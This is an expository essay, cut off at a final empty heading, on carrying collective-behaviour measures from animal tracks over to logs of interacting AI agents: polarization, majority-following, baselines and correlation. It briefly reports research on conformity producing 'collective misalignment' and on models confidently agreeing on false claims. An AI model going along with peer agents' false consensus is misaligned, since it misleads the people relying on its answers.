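# Animal movement data and logs of interacting AI agents: which measures of collective behaviour carry over

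## Movement tracks and agent logs as data

Collective behaviour refers to group-level patterns that appear when members of a group respond to one another, such as a flock of starlings turning together, a school of fish circling, or a cloud of midges moving together. For a long time, biologists had little more than film and the naked eye to study it. Since the 2000s, synchronised cameras and satellite tags have recorded the positions of individual animals many times a second, and physicists have supplied statistics for analysing them, several borrowed from the theory of magnets. These statistics reduce thousands of positions to a few numbers, such as how closely the animals' headings agree, or the distance over which their changes of course are correlated.

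Some researchers now apply the same statistics to groups of AI programs that exchange messages. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) had the members of about 10,000 such groups debate mathematics problems and political statements, then fitted the changes of opinion with a version of the Ising model, a standard model of magnets. Whether a measure carries over depends on the input it needs, and movement tracks and agent logs differ more than one would expect from their shared vocabulary.

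### Tracks of animals

A track is the sequence of positions of one animal over time, reconstructed from images or tags. Sinhuber, van der Vaart and colleagues published the tracks of 19 swarms of midges (small non-biting flies), with 15 to 94 insects in each, in *Three-dimensional time-resolved trajectories from laboratory insect swarms* (2019). Male midges gather at dusk over a visual landmark, which in this experiment was a black plate on the floor of an acrylic box. Three synchronised cameras photographed the swarm 100 times a second. Software located each midge in every image as a small patch of pixels and computed the line of sight from the camera through that patch. It placed a midge wherever lines from all three cameras nearly met. A second program then joined these positions over time. It used a midge's recent flight to predict its position in the next image, then continued the track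 with the midge nearest that point. If the choice was ambiguous, it usually ended the track.

The resulting file has one row for each midge at each moment, with eleven columns: an identity number, three coordinates, the time, three components of velocity and three of acceleration. The cameras measure only the positions. Sinhuber and colleagues computed the velocities and accelerations from the positions in nine neighbouring images, with some smoothing, because raw differences between successive positions amplify small errors.

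Flocks outdoors are harder to film. Mora, Walczak and colleagues (2015), in *Local equilibrium in bird flocks*, recorded starlings over Rome at 170 images a second but kept only one position every tenth of a second, since the birds beat their wings about ten times a second and the beat disturbs the measured path. Their heading for bird i is the direction from one position to the next, scaled to length 1:

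s_i(t) = [r_i(t + Δt) − r_i(t)] / |r_i(t + Δt) − r_i(t)|

where r_i(t) is the bird's position and Δt is 0.1 seconds. Such recordings are short. According to *Short-range interaction vs long-range correlation in bird flocks* (2014), a flock leaves the cameras' common field of view after 10 to 12 seconds at most. They can be very large, though: *Social interactions dominate speed control in driving natural flocks toward criticality* (2013) draws on 21 flocking events with 122 to 4,268 birds and up to 40 successive snapshots of each. Tags work the other way round, with few animals and long journeys. Sun, Wang and colleagues, in *Networked Collective Dynamics in Animal Ecology and Cell Biology*, describe a study in which lightweight GPS devices followed up to ten homing pigeons on their flights and revealed a stable order of leaders and followers.

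This invented excerpt shows the format of movement data. Five birds fly in two dimensions. Positions are in metres, and headings are in degrees anticlockwise from the x-axis.

| Bird | Position at 0.0 s | Position at 0.1 s | Position at 0.2 s | Heading, first interval | Heading, second interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 0.10) | (1.99, 0.25) | 5.7° | 8.6° |
| B | (0.80, 1.10) | (1.79, 1.22) | (2.77, 1.40) | 6.9° | 10.4° |
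| C | (1.60, −0.50) | (2.60, −0.45) | (3.60, −0.34) | 2.9° | 6.3° |
| D | (−0.90, 0.70) | (0.09, 0.85) | (1.07, 1.05) | 8.6° | 11.5° |
| E | (0.30, 2.00) | (1.28, 2.20) | (2.24, 2.46) | 11.5° | 15.2° |

All five birds share one physical space, so we can calculate the distance between any two (A and B start 1.36 metres apart). The data include a value for every bird at every time step. All five birds turn left by roughly three to four degrees between the first interval and the second. A may have followed B, or all five may have seen a hawk on the right, but the data don't record what a bird perceived or where it wanted to go.

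### Language-model agents and their logs

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by drawing one piece, appending it and repeating. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a software logging standard, uses "agent" for a language model combined with reasoning, logic and access to outside information. In practice, the surrounding software lets the model call tools that run programs, search the web or send email, and returns the results to it as text.

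The only text that affects a model's next output is its context, which consists of the instructions, the earlier messages it receives, and the tool results. The model consists of a large set of fixed numbers, called weights. The computer combines these with the context to calculate a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, which differ from context to context and are lost unless someone saves them. People who run a model on their own machines can save its activations, but customers who rent access usually cannot.

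The sampling temperature controls how much the output varies when the same context is given again. Suppose the model has computed a score z_k for each candidate piece of text k. With sampling temperature τ, it picks k with probability

p_k = exp(z_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

If "yes" has score 2 and "no" has score 1, a temperature of 1 yields "yes" 73% of the time, a temperature of 0.5 yields it 88% of the time, and close to zero the model practically always answers "yes". (El and colleagues also have a "temperature". Theirs is a parameter of the fitted magnet equation and sets how loosely agents follow social pressure, which is a different thing.)

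Agents are copies if they run on the same language model with the same weights, even if their prompts differ. Two copies given the same context assign the same probabilities to possible answers, so any difference between their answers comes from random sampling. Designers who want variety therefore vary the contexts. Most of El and colleagues' groups had 32 copies, each given its own personal profile or worked mathematics problem. One larger experiment mixed 32 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with 32 copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

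An agent log records the prompts, messages, tool calls and outputs of a group of AI agents. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), describes these logs as semi-structured. The logging software fixes the fields, such as which model ran and which event triggered which, but the contents of the fields are free text. Depending on the system, a log may include messages between agents, the inputs and results of each operation, timestamps, any reasoning the agent wrote down, and the permissions under which it acted. *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses a simpler format in which exactly one agent acts at each step t. The record of that step is the tuple (x_t, y_t, a(t), step number, agent identity), where x_t is the complete input, y_t the output and a(t) the agent whose turn it was. Real logs often lack some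 of this information. For example, the full prompt is missing from some cases in *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a collection of logs from the code-hosting site GitHub.

Here is an invented log of three agents, P, Q and R, deciding whether to release a piece of software.

| Time | Written by | Readable by | Tool call | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | P | Q, R | none | The fix looks complete. Release. |
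| 09:00:09 | Q | P | ran the tests: 212 passed | Tests pass. Release. |
| 09:00:31 | R | P, Q | opened the list of changed files | One changed file has no test. Hold. |
| 09:00:40 | P | Q, R | none | R is right about that file. Hold. |

The intervals between events are irregular, and only one agent acts at a time. There are no coordinates, so the distance between P and Q is undefined. Each record is a discrete piece of text, and the difference between "release" and "hold" can't be measured in degrees like a change of direction. Unlike a movement track, the table has a column showing who could read what. Anyone with the log can therefore establish, without any statistics, that R wrote "hold" without access to Q's test result.

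### From record to interpretation

With any collective measure, researchers take the same five steps to get from recorded data to a claim. They choose a state for each individual, combine the states into a statistic for the group, compare that statistic with a baseline (its value in a comparable group whose members do not interact), infer some form of interaction from the difference, and interpret the result as a kind of collective behaviour. *Collective behaviour without collective order in wild swarms of midges* (Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues, 2013), a study of swarms of 100 to 600 midges in the parks of Rome, is a good example because it includes all five.

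They used velocity as the individual state. This choice can decide whether a study finds a correlation. *Experimental evidence of male–male interaction in laboratory swarms of Anopheles gambiae mosquitoes* (Iacomelli, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reports strong correlation in the mosquitoes' speeds but almost none in their velocities, which include the direction of flight. With agents the choice is wider and less natural, because they have no common space and therefore no position, heading or speed. Researchers have to derive a state from the agents' text instead. El and colleagues restricted the answers to two, coded +1 and −1, and asked each agent five times in each round. They used the average of the five votes as the agent's opinion, which can take only six values: ±0.2, ±0.6 and ±1.

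The lack of space in agent logs also limits which statistics carry over. Attanasi and colleagues computed polarization, which measures how well the headings agree on a scale from 0 to 1, and found about 0.21 for midges against about 0.97 for starlings. The five invented birds score 0.999. A similar average is easy to compute for agents. In the invented log, the mean of the latest answers goes from +1/3 after R's message to −1/3 after P changes its answer. Attanasi and colleagues' more informative statistic was the connected correlation. They subtracted the overall motion of the swarm from each midge's velocity, multiplied the remainders of every pair, and averaged the products over pairs at similar distances. The subtraction removes any turn that all the animals make together. The correlation was positive between close neighbours and first fell to zero at about 19 centimetres, roughly four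 times the distance between nearest neighbours. The products can also be computed from an agent log, but there is no distance by which to sort them.

As a baseline, Attanasi and colleagues simulated particles that are attracted to a landmark but ignore one another. This artificial swarm looks remarkably like a real one, but its total correlation was about 0.15, while the natural swarms reached values up to 100 times larger. Independent midges have little reason to deviate from the average in the same way at the same moment, whereas independent copies of one model may well give the same answer to the same question. When they do, a baseline near zero is far too low. Standard swarm models treat individuals as interchangeable, an assumption that fits copies of a model better than it fits insects. In one of Iacomelli and colleagues' swarms, the average speed of individual mosquitoes ranged from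 0.37 to 0.75 metres a second, and each kept to its own narrow range.

To address the baseline problem, El and colleagues tested a prediction rule that uses an agent's profile and the question but ignores all messages. It predicted the next opinion about as well as guessing for three of their four models and somewhat better for the fourth, Gemma-3n-E4B (59 to 61, where guessing gives 50). Their full rule, which includes messages, scored 75 to 86. This is decent evidence that messages matter in these groups, though removing messages from a prediction rule is not the same as running the agents without them.

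### Correlation and interaction

Most of the disputes arise at the fourth step, from a statistic to an interaction. Two individuals interact if the state of one changes the state of the other. They are correlated if, in the record, one tends to deviate from the average when the other does. Iacomelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with three mosquitoes. A responds to B, and B responds to C, which is out of A's range. All three end up with similar speeds, so A and C are correlated although they never interact.

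Inferring interaction from correlation can also fail altogether. The animals may all be responding to the same outside stimulus, as when experimenters play the recorded sound of females and male mosquitoes all speed up. Interaction may leave no visible correlation if the group is small and chance fluctuations hide it. Attanasi and colleagues wrote in 2013 that correlation implies an effective interaction. Iacomelli and colleagues are rightly more careful, since an individual's habits alone can produce correlation. Two mosquitoes that are always fast and circle in neighbouring spots will look synchronised whether or not they notice each other.

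They tested for this by shuffling the data. In one test they swapped the places around which the mosquitoes circled, a million times per swarm, which kept each insect's habits but changed its neighbours. Correlation extended as far as in the real swarm in at most 1% of the shuffled versions. In another test they kept the positions and gave each mosquito, at each moment, a speed drawn at random from its own record. In large swarms, about half of the correlation remained. So about half of the correlation that a naive analysis would attribute to interaction requires no synchronisation. The rest is their evidence that the males adjust to one another.

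Not all mosquito researchers accept that much interaction. In *The complex swarming dynamics of malaria mosquitoes*, Cribellier, Poda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed swarms of up to 26 males of a related species and found that males fly in much the same way alone as in company. A simulation in which mosquitoes respond only to the landmark and the sunset reproduced the loops and the dense centre of the swarm. Swarm size could explain the disagreement. Iacomelli and colleagues detected interaction in their swarms of 80 to 400 insects but not in those of 10 to 80, and by that result the swarms Cribellier and colleagues studied were too small for interaction to be detected.

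In the invented log, P and Q both begin with "release". Q could read P's message and may have followed it, but if the two are copies, Q may equally have written "release" without reading it. Similarly, two mosquitoes near one landmark may be responding to the landmark rather than to each other. P's later reversal is better evidence of influence because it comes after R's objection and mentions it, but the mention is also agent output and does not prove that the objection caused the reversal.

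Designed wiring and fuller observation both bear on this step, and mostly they help. Nobody can look up which starlings a starling attends to. Mora and colleagues had to assume that the influence of bird j on bird i fades exponentially with j's rank among i's neighbours,

J_ij = J exp(−k_ij / n_c)

where k_ij is 1 for the nearest neighbour, 2 for the next and so on. They then estimated the strength J and the range n_c from the tracks, because a separate number for every pair would have been more than the data could determine. El and colleagues instead wrote the network down before the experiment began. Each pair of agents had a friendly tie, an unfriendly tie or none, and the software sorted incoming messages into two inboxes accordingly. What was left to estimate was how strongly each kind of tie pulls. The price is that some of the resulting pattern comes from the experimenters, who decided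 who would hear from whom and under what label. Fuller observation has no such price. A complete log contains the exact text in front of P when it changed its answer, and a researcher can delete R's message from that text and run P again, which nobody can do with a bird.

Finally, correlations among agents have to be interpreted without an evolutionary history. Attanasi and colleagues concluded that swarms are collective despite their disorder, and they could also explain the grouping, since males swarm to attract females. Sun and colleagues list the usual benefits of schooling for fish, including a lower risk of being eaten, better foraging and, more tentatively, less effort when swimming in the wake of neighbours. These explanations appeal to natural selection, so a biologist has grounds to expect that a strong correlation benefits the animals that show it. The agents studied by El and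 colleagues have no such history as a group. The experimenters put 32 of them on a network for eight rounds, and a high correlation among them may help with the task, hinder it or have no effect on it.

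## Measuring order without positions or headings

An order parameter is one number for a whole group, near 0 when its members are in disorder and 1 when they are in perfect order. For moving animals, the usual order parameter is polarization. Researchers scale each animal's velocity v_i to length 1, average these unit vectors over all N animals and take the length of the average:

Φ = |(1/N) Σ_i v_i / |v_i||

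Suppose four birds fly at 0, 0, 90 and 180 degrees. Their unit vectors are (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which average to (0.25, 0.25). The length of that vector is 0.35.

Birds that ignore one another also score above 0, because random directions seldom cancel exactly. If N birds head in independent directions in a plane, with every direction equally likely, their polarization averages about 0.89/√N. This chance level is about 0.44 for four birds, so the birds in the example are less aligned than four birds with random headings would be on average. For 100 birds it is 0.09. In three dimensions the constant is 0.92, so the chance level for swarms of 100 to 600 midges is between 0.09 and 0.04. The 0.21 that Attanasi and colleagues measured is more than twice the chance level. They also found that a swarm's polarization occasionally rose well above the range expected of an uncorrelated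 group, and took this as a first hint of interaction.

A group with low polarization can still be ordered in other ways. Fish circling in a ring have a polarization near 0 because their headings cancel out. Attanasi and colleagues therefore also computed an order parameter for rotation and one for expansion and contraction, and the midges scored low on both.

Heading is an unusually convenient state for this purpose. Every moving animal always has one, and all headings are in the same units, so a difference of ten degrees means the same for any two birds. No direction is privileged, so Φ stays the same if the whole flock turns by 40 degrees, and the chance level follows from geometry alone. This last property fails for migrating birds, which would all fly south and have high polarization even if they didn't interact. The usual states for agents each lack some of these properties.

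### Two answers

The simplest state is a choice between two answers, coded +1 and −1. If N₊ agents give the first answer and N₋ the second, their average, the group opinion, is

m = (N₊ − N₋) / N

This is polarization for animals that can move only left or right, except that m keeps its sign. The absolute value |m| runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. If N agents choose by fair coin flips, |m| averages about 0.80/√N, which is 0.11 for 50 agents. The chance average is much higher in small groups, reaching 0.5 for three agents. With three agents |m| can only be 1/3 or 1, so the two-to-one votes in the invented log show the least agreement possible.

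The researcher chooses both the question and the two permitted answers, which loses the agents' reasons, their doubts, and any third option, such as releasing the software without the untested file. El and colleagues recovered some of the doubt by taking five votes from each agent. Alongside the group's average opinion, they measured conviction, the average of the squared individual opinions. Four agents at +1, +1, −1 and −1 have a group opinion of 0 and a conviction of 1. Four agents at +0.2, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.2 also have a group opinion of 0, but a conviction of 0.04. El and colleagues call the second pattern "indifference" and the first "polarization", meaning two opposed camps, which is nearly the reverse of what the word means for flocks. Conviction also has a chance level. An agent that answers at random five times has an expected squared average of 0.2, so a completely undecided group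 scores about 0.2, not 0. El and colleagues set their thresholds so that indifference, polarization and consensus each covered a third of all observations. The overall shares therefore mean little, but the shift away from indifference over the eight rounds is informative.

Unlike directions, two answers are rarely interchangeable. If a model independently answers "release" nine times out of ten, m averages 0.8 even when the agents exchange no messages. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) ran into this problem in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* when they named the two opinions "yes" and "no", because the models strongly favoured "yes". They switched to the letters k and z, which have no relevant meaning, and swapped the letters' roles with probability one half at each step, which removed the slight remaining preference. Swapping wasn't enough with "yes" and "no", because agents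 often failed to adopt an opinion that everyone else already held when it was labelled "no" at that step.

Without a random baseline, chance agreement is easy to mistake for coordination. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) let agents on a network choose red or blue and recorded the largest connected group of one colour. For most of the openly available models, agents that could message their neighbours formed groups no larger than the random baseline, and sometimes significantly smaller. Llama 3 8B did better, but when its agents could communicate, every one of its largest groups was red, so its advantage may come from a preference for red.

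### More answers and free text

With K possible answers, researchers can report the share p_k of agents that gave each answer, or condense the shares into the entropy

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

The entropy H of the agents' answers is 0 when all agents agree and ln K when the answers are spread evenly over K options, so 1 − H/ln K behaves like an order parameter. This measure suits *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), in which 24 agents choose among three five-letter strings and the software shuffles the order of the strings at every query. The strings have no meaning that could make one more attractive than another, so the three answers are about as interchangeable as directions of movement.

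Three such labels can be treated as headings of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the polarization formula then applies unchanged. If the 24 agents split 16, 4 and 4, polarization is 0.50, against a chance level of 0.18, and the entropy measure is 0.21, against a chance level of 0.04. The two measures give different values for the same vote, so a figure for "order" means little without its formula and chance level.

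Entropy also ignores how close answers are to one another. Headings of 0 and 1 degree are almost the same, and so are price estimates of 100 and 101 dollars, but entropy treats those estimates as just as different as 100 and 900. A state measured on a continuous scale avoids this. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) uses a credence, a number for how strongly the model favours a single factual claim, which the researchers read from the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of text. They concede that one number for one claim is simpler than beliefs in deployed systems, and that commercial models often don't disclose the probabilities in full. It also matters whether the claim agents agree on is true, and some of the tested models agreed confidently on false claims.

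For free text, the usual candidate is an embedding. An embedding model is a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors with similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Averaging this cosine over all pairs of agents gives a number c̄ for the whole group. For unit vectors it is directly related to polarization:

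Φ² = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) c̄

The six pairs among the four birds have cosines 1, 0, 0, 0, −1 and −1, which average −1/6. Φ² is therefore 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, and Φ is 0.35, as before.

For independent headings, c̄ averages 0 and Φ shrinks as the group grows. But unrelated texts usually have an embedding similarity above 0, because embedding models tend to place their vectors in one part of the space. Agents that answer the same question also share a topic and much of their vocabulary. If we assume, for illustration, that independent texts have an average similarity of 0.3, the chance levels compare as follows.

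| Group size | Random headings in a plane | Two answers, fair coins | Embeddings with similarity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.55 |

Independent agents would produce a polarization of 0.55 with these embeddings, although the same value computed from the headings of 1,000 agents would be overwhelming evidence of order. The baseline for independent agents therefore has to be measured in an experiment, for example by comparing answers from agents that receive the same question but can't read one another's output. The baseline differs between embedding models, so raw similarities from studies that use different models aren't comparable.

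Whoever trained the embedding model largely determines how it represents an agent's state, and a researcher can't say what most of the numbers in a vector mean. Embeddings capture a text's topic better than its stance on that topic. "Release, the tests pass" and "Don't release, the tests pass" will usually get similar vectors because their wording is nearly the same, even though they support opposite decisions. For a question with a fixed set of answers, vote shares are a better measure.

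### The majority force

The study by De Marzo and colleagues makes the most developed use of m as an order parameter. All agents in a group are copies of one model, and half start with each opinion. At each step the software picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the other agents, described as its friends, with random names and their current opinions. The prompt asks the agent which opinion it wants to support. The question has no right answer, and the prompt doesn't tell the agent to agree with the others. The agent isn't shown its own current opinion and doesn't remember earlier steps. N steps count as one unit of time, so each agent gets one turn per unit on average.

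De Marzo and colleagues call |m| the coordination level C. For each model, they ran a group of 50 agents 20 times, for ten units of time per run. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity (C = 1) in every run, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B moved towards unanimity but did not reach it within the ten units.

To explain the difference, they measured how likely an agent is to choose the first opinion when the group opinion is m. For nine of ten models this adoption curve closely followed

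P(m) = (tanh(βm) + 1) / 2

where β, the majority force, is the only number that differs between models. (GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception and leaned slightly against small majorities.) Suppose 60% of a large group supports k, so that m = 0.2. With β = 0 an agent picks k half the time. With β = 1 it picks k 60% of the time, which just reproduces the existing share, and with β = 3 it does so 77% of the time and enlarges the majority.

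The same curve describes the spins in the Curie-Weiss model, a simple model of a magnet in which every spin interacts with every other. It has a threshold at β = 1. When an agent takes its turn, its old opinion is m on average and its new one is tanh(βm), so over one unit of time

dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m ≈ (β − 1)m for small m

If β is below 1, small majorities shrink and C stays near its chance level. If β is above 1, small majorities grow until m = tanh(βm). For β = 1.5, they stop growing at m = 0.86, with about 46 or 47 of 50 agents in the majority.

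Full agreement needs a stronger majority force, because agents keep straying. In a unanimous group, an agent still picks the other opinion with probability of about e^(−2β) when its turn comes. So roughly N·e^(−2β) agents are out of line at any time, and this number falls to one when

β = (log N) / 2

with the natural logarithm. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold by comparing the gap between m and 1 with the size of random fluctuations. It is about 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Above it, the time to full agreement grows slowly, with the logarithm of N. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so agreement is still possible but takes impractically long.

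For most models, β also fell as the list of other agents grew longer. The falling β meets the rising threshold at a critical group size, which De Marzo and colleagues put at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet they found no limit up to 1,000, the largest size they tried. The critical size rose with a model's score on a standard knowledge test. De Marzo and colleagues compare it with Dunbar's number, a proposed limit of about 200 relationships per person. The measured times to agreement are weak evidence for the largest groups, because the figure for 1,000 copies of GPT-4 Turbo comes from a single run.

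In their robustness checks, raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 0.6 or 1.0 made no substantial difference, but rewording the prompt affected some models. With two of the five wordings, Llama 3 70B no longer followed the tanh curve well. So β depends on both the model and the prompt, and the critical size of 30 for Llama 3 70B may also change with the prompt.

### Later tests

All ten models in the preprint date from 2023 and 2024. *Science Advances* published a revised version in 2026, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, whose abstract gives critical sizes above 1,000 for advanced models. The shape of the curve has held up well in newer models. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite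 and two sizes of Qwen3, with step-by-step reasoning off or at its minimum in those four. They used 100 pairs of opinions, most of them meaningful, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. To fit these they had to add a second number, the shared preference h:

P(m) = (tanh[β(m + h)] + 1) / 2

With h above 0, agents in an evenly split group lean towards the first opinion, so a high C no longer means that they chose arbitrarily and then followed one another. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, also found an S-shaped curve when they varied how many peers endorsed a claim. The curve's threshold moved with the claim's plausibility, the source's reliability and the agent's disposition.

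The critical sizes have replicated less well. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, measured β for six models with the original prompt. The critical size was about 900 for GPT-4o, compared with 80 in the original study, and about 1,600 for Llama 3.3 70B, a newer version of the model in that study. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed the majority so reliably at every size that he found no limit. Itkin doesn't claim to match the original values, and says his method overestimates β in small groups.

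Much of the gap, though, comes from how critical size is defined. Itkin defines it as the group size at which β falls to 1, while De Marzo and colleagues use the far stricter threshold of (log N)/2. Itkin found a constant β of about 1.9 for DeepSeek's chat model and concluded that its critical size is infinite, but under the stricter definition it is about 45 agents. Both results are correct, since a very large group of these agents would keep a majority of more than 90% indefinitely but would almost never be unanimous. A reported critical size is therefore ambiguous unless its definition is given.

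They also disagree about why β falls. De Marzo and colleagues asked the models to name the more frequent letter in a list. GPT-3.5 Turbo was correct 80% of the time for nearly balanced lists of 501 letters, better than GPT-4o, although it barely follows majorities when asked for its own opinion. They concluded that the decline comes from the social framing and not from poor counting. Itkin added the exact tally to GPT-4o's prompt, and the decline disappeared, so he attributes it to how the model reads the list. But he also reports that GPT-4o showed no decline when asked only which opinion was more common, which seems to support De Marzo and colleagues instead. Both of his results would make sense if models can count a long list when asked to, but count it less accurately when given another task.

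"Critical size" can even have the opposite meaning. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied agents that have to settle on one of two words. According to City St George's, the London university where Flint works, the winning word was more predictable in larger populations for every model and word pair, and became practically certain above a size that ranged from two agents to around ten thousand. For De Marzo and colleagues, by contrast, growth makes unanimity harder to reach.

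### Order and disagreement

All of these measures equate order with agreement. This is risky because a group can be strongly correlated but hardly aligned, as the midges are. Attanasi and colleagues explain this by comparing the midges to magnets. Slightly above the temperature at which a magnet orders, its spins still point in all directions, but they respond to a disturbance as strongly as they do slightly below that temperature.

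Agents with a majority force β a little below 1 are the closest equivalent. They form no lasting majority, but they influence one another, so chance majorities take longer to die out. In a large group, the variance of m multiplied by N is then about 1/(1 − β), which is 1 for independent coins and 4 for β = 0.75. With 50 agents and β = 0.75, C averages roughly 0.2, nearly double the 0.11 of fair coins. Most people would still call 0.2 disorder, and a researcher would need many runs to see the difference. El and colleagues calculated a similar variance by running their fitted equation at many temperatures, and found that their groups were on the ordered side of the transition.

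Order is harder to measure among agents that divide labour, because they are supposed to differ. De Marzo warns in Dolan's news report on the study, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), that majority-following "says nothing about division of labor". *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of order that a measure of agreement would not detect. Wang arranged 81 agents in a triangular grid and had each take one of three roles. Each agent saw only its own role and those of its six neighbours, and the shared goal was that no neighbours should have the same role.

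In a perfect solution each role has exactly 27 agents, so the vote shares are even and the entropy-based order parameter is 0. If the three roles are drawn as headings, polarization is also 0, below the chance level of 0.10. The right order parameter is the number of conflicts, meaning pairs of neighbours with the same role. The grid has 243 neighbouring pairs, and random roles would put about 81 of them in conflict. After 40 rounds, the groups running on GPT-6.2 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 17 conflicts each and the one on Qwen3.8-27B had 22. Claude Opus 5.5 reached zero conflicts from both starting arrangements, in rounds 22 and 34. Wang had given every agent a die whose weights it could set, and Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that regularly used it to leave arrangements where no single change of role would have helped. Two runs of one model are a small sample, but all four groups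 ended far below 81, so their agents must have been responding to their neighbours.

Wang could count conflicts because he had written the rule that defines them. Where no such rule exists, researchers can check whether roles are spread more evenly than expected by chance. If 24 agents independently pick one of three tasks at random, they split exactly 8, 8 and 8 about once in 30 runs. A group that does so every time is either coordinating or being coordinated by someone else. In the invented log, Q ran the tests and R looked for untested files, so they duplicated no work, and their disagreement over the release was useful. But if their prompts had assigned them those tasks, the designer would have divided the work. Testing whether the agents can divide it themselves would require running them again without assigned tasks.

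## Measures built on distance and density

Polarization does not depend on where the animals are. To show that a disordered swarm can still behave collectively, Attanasi and colleagues needed measures that relate the movements of two midges to the distance between them. These measures are the hardest to apply to individuals that have no positions.

### The midge experiment

Three synchronised cameras photographed each swarm 170 times a second. Two stood three to six metres apart, and the third stood close to one of them to help when one midge hid another. The study covers 21 recordings of three species.

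The overall motion that Attanasi and colleagues subtracted from each midge's velocity includes rotation and expansion as well as movement in one direction. They divided the remainder by its typical size in that swarm, which gives a deviation δφ_i without units. The connected correlation at distance r is then

C(r) = average of δφ_i · δφ_j over all pairs i ≠ j that are a distance r apart

C(r) is positive if midges a distance r apart tend to deviate in the same direction, negative if they tend to deviate in opposite directions, and near 0 if their deviations are unrelated. The correlation length r₀ is the distance at which C(r) first crosses zero, about 19 centimetres in these swarms.

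A correlation can be strong but short, or weak but long. To capture both strength and reach in one number, they added up the products for all pairs closer than r and took the value at the correlation length:

Q(r) = (1/N) Σ δφ_i · δφ_j, over pairs i ≠ j closer than r

χ = Q(r₀)

They call χ the susceptibility, though they concede that the name isn't strictly correct for animals. In a magnet, χ equals the response to an outside field. Roughly, χ is the sum of one midge's correlations with all the others within r₀. If a midge has a correlation of 0.1 with each of 50 others, the sum is 5.

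In the non-interacting baseline, particles moved at random while a spring-like force pulled each one towards the centre. The baseline's χ was about 0.15, and natural swarms exceeded this by up to 100 times. In the study's supplementary data, χ averaged over each recording ranges from 0.32 for a swarm of 80 midges to 5.57 for one of 607, or 2 to 37 times the baseline. The factor of 100 presumably comes from single moments within a recording.

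Susceptibility was higher in denser swarms. Attanasi and colleagues infer that a midge responds to all others within a fixed range, so it has more neighbours to respond to in a denser swarm. But starlings respond to a fixed number of neighbours however far away these are, so density should make no difference to them. Attanasi and colleagues put the midges' range at 2 to 5 centimetres, based on two crude estimates that they describe as possibly equally unreliable. That range is compatible with the distance at which such insects hear one another, but far less than the 19 centimetres over which the midges' deviations are correlated.

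Influence can travel this far because neighbours pass it on, as with Iacomelli and colleagues' three mosquitoes. Cavagna, Cimarelli and colleagues (2009), in *Scale-free correlations in bird flocks*, compare this to the game of telephone, in which each player whispers only to the next but a phrase may survive many whispers. They measured 24 starling flocks, in which a bird interacts with about seven others, and found that the correlation length grew in proportion to the size of the flock, for both speed and direction. They also describe a highly ordered group in which everyone follows one leader. A follower that strays has very little effect on the other followers, so their deviations are independent. Agents that all take instructions from one coordinator could likewise give near-unanimous answers, with no correlation between their departures from them.

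Correlation that grows with the group is often taken as a sign that the group is near an ordering threshold. Both studies draw that link, but it needs care. *Unifying Interpretations of Phase Transitions in the Vicsek Model* (2025) examined a standard simulation in which each particle adopts the average direction of its neighbours, with some error. The threshold-like growth of the correlation length vanished in large systems, and the paper attributes the growth to small system size. But the simulations enlarged the space while keeping 512 particles, so density also fell, which would weaken correlations by itself.

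### Wind and other disturbances

Attanasi and colleagues use a gust of wind to explain why they subtract the swarm's overall motion. If the gust carries the whole swarm sideways, all the midges move nearly in parallel and the products of their raw velocities are large, although no midge has responded to another. The subtraction removes this effect. They conclude that a nonzero connected correlation is "unambiguous proof that there is interaction".

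This goes too far, because the subtraction removes only a disturbance's effect on the swarm as a whole. *Environmental Perturbations Induce Correlations in Midge Swarms* (van der Vaart, Sinhuber and colleagues, 2020) measured the correlations that remain. In undisturbed laboratory swarms, the correlation length was always shorter than the typical distance between nearest neighbours. The swarms were then disturbed with a fan, varying light, bursts of noise, and sudden or repeated movements of the black marker over which the midges gather. Every disturbance increased the correlation length, in some cases to about the size of the swarm, and in disturbed swarms it grew with the number of midges. This may explain why wild swarms show long correlations and laboratory swarms don't.

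Van der Vaart and colleagues simulated a swarm whose particles are subject only to random kicks and a pull towards the centre. When they displaced the whole swarm, long correlations appeared and the susceptibility rose with swarm size, as in wild midge swarms. They regard the pull towards the centre as itself a product of interaction, so they don't conclude that midges ignore one another. But their result means that a long correlation can't by itself show that one midge responds to another's changes of direction. Copies of one language model can produce a connected correlation without interacting at all, because they share preferences.

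### When all pairs are equally far apart

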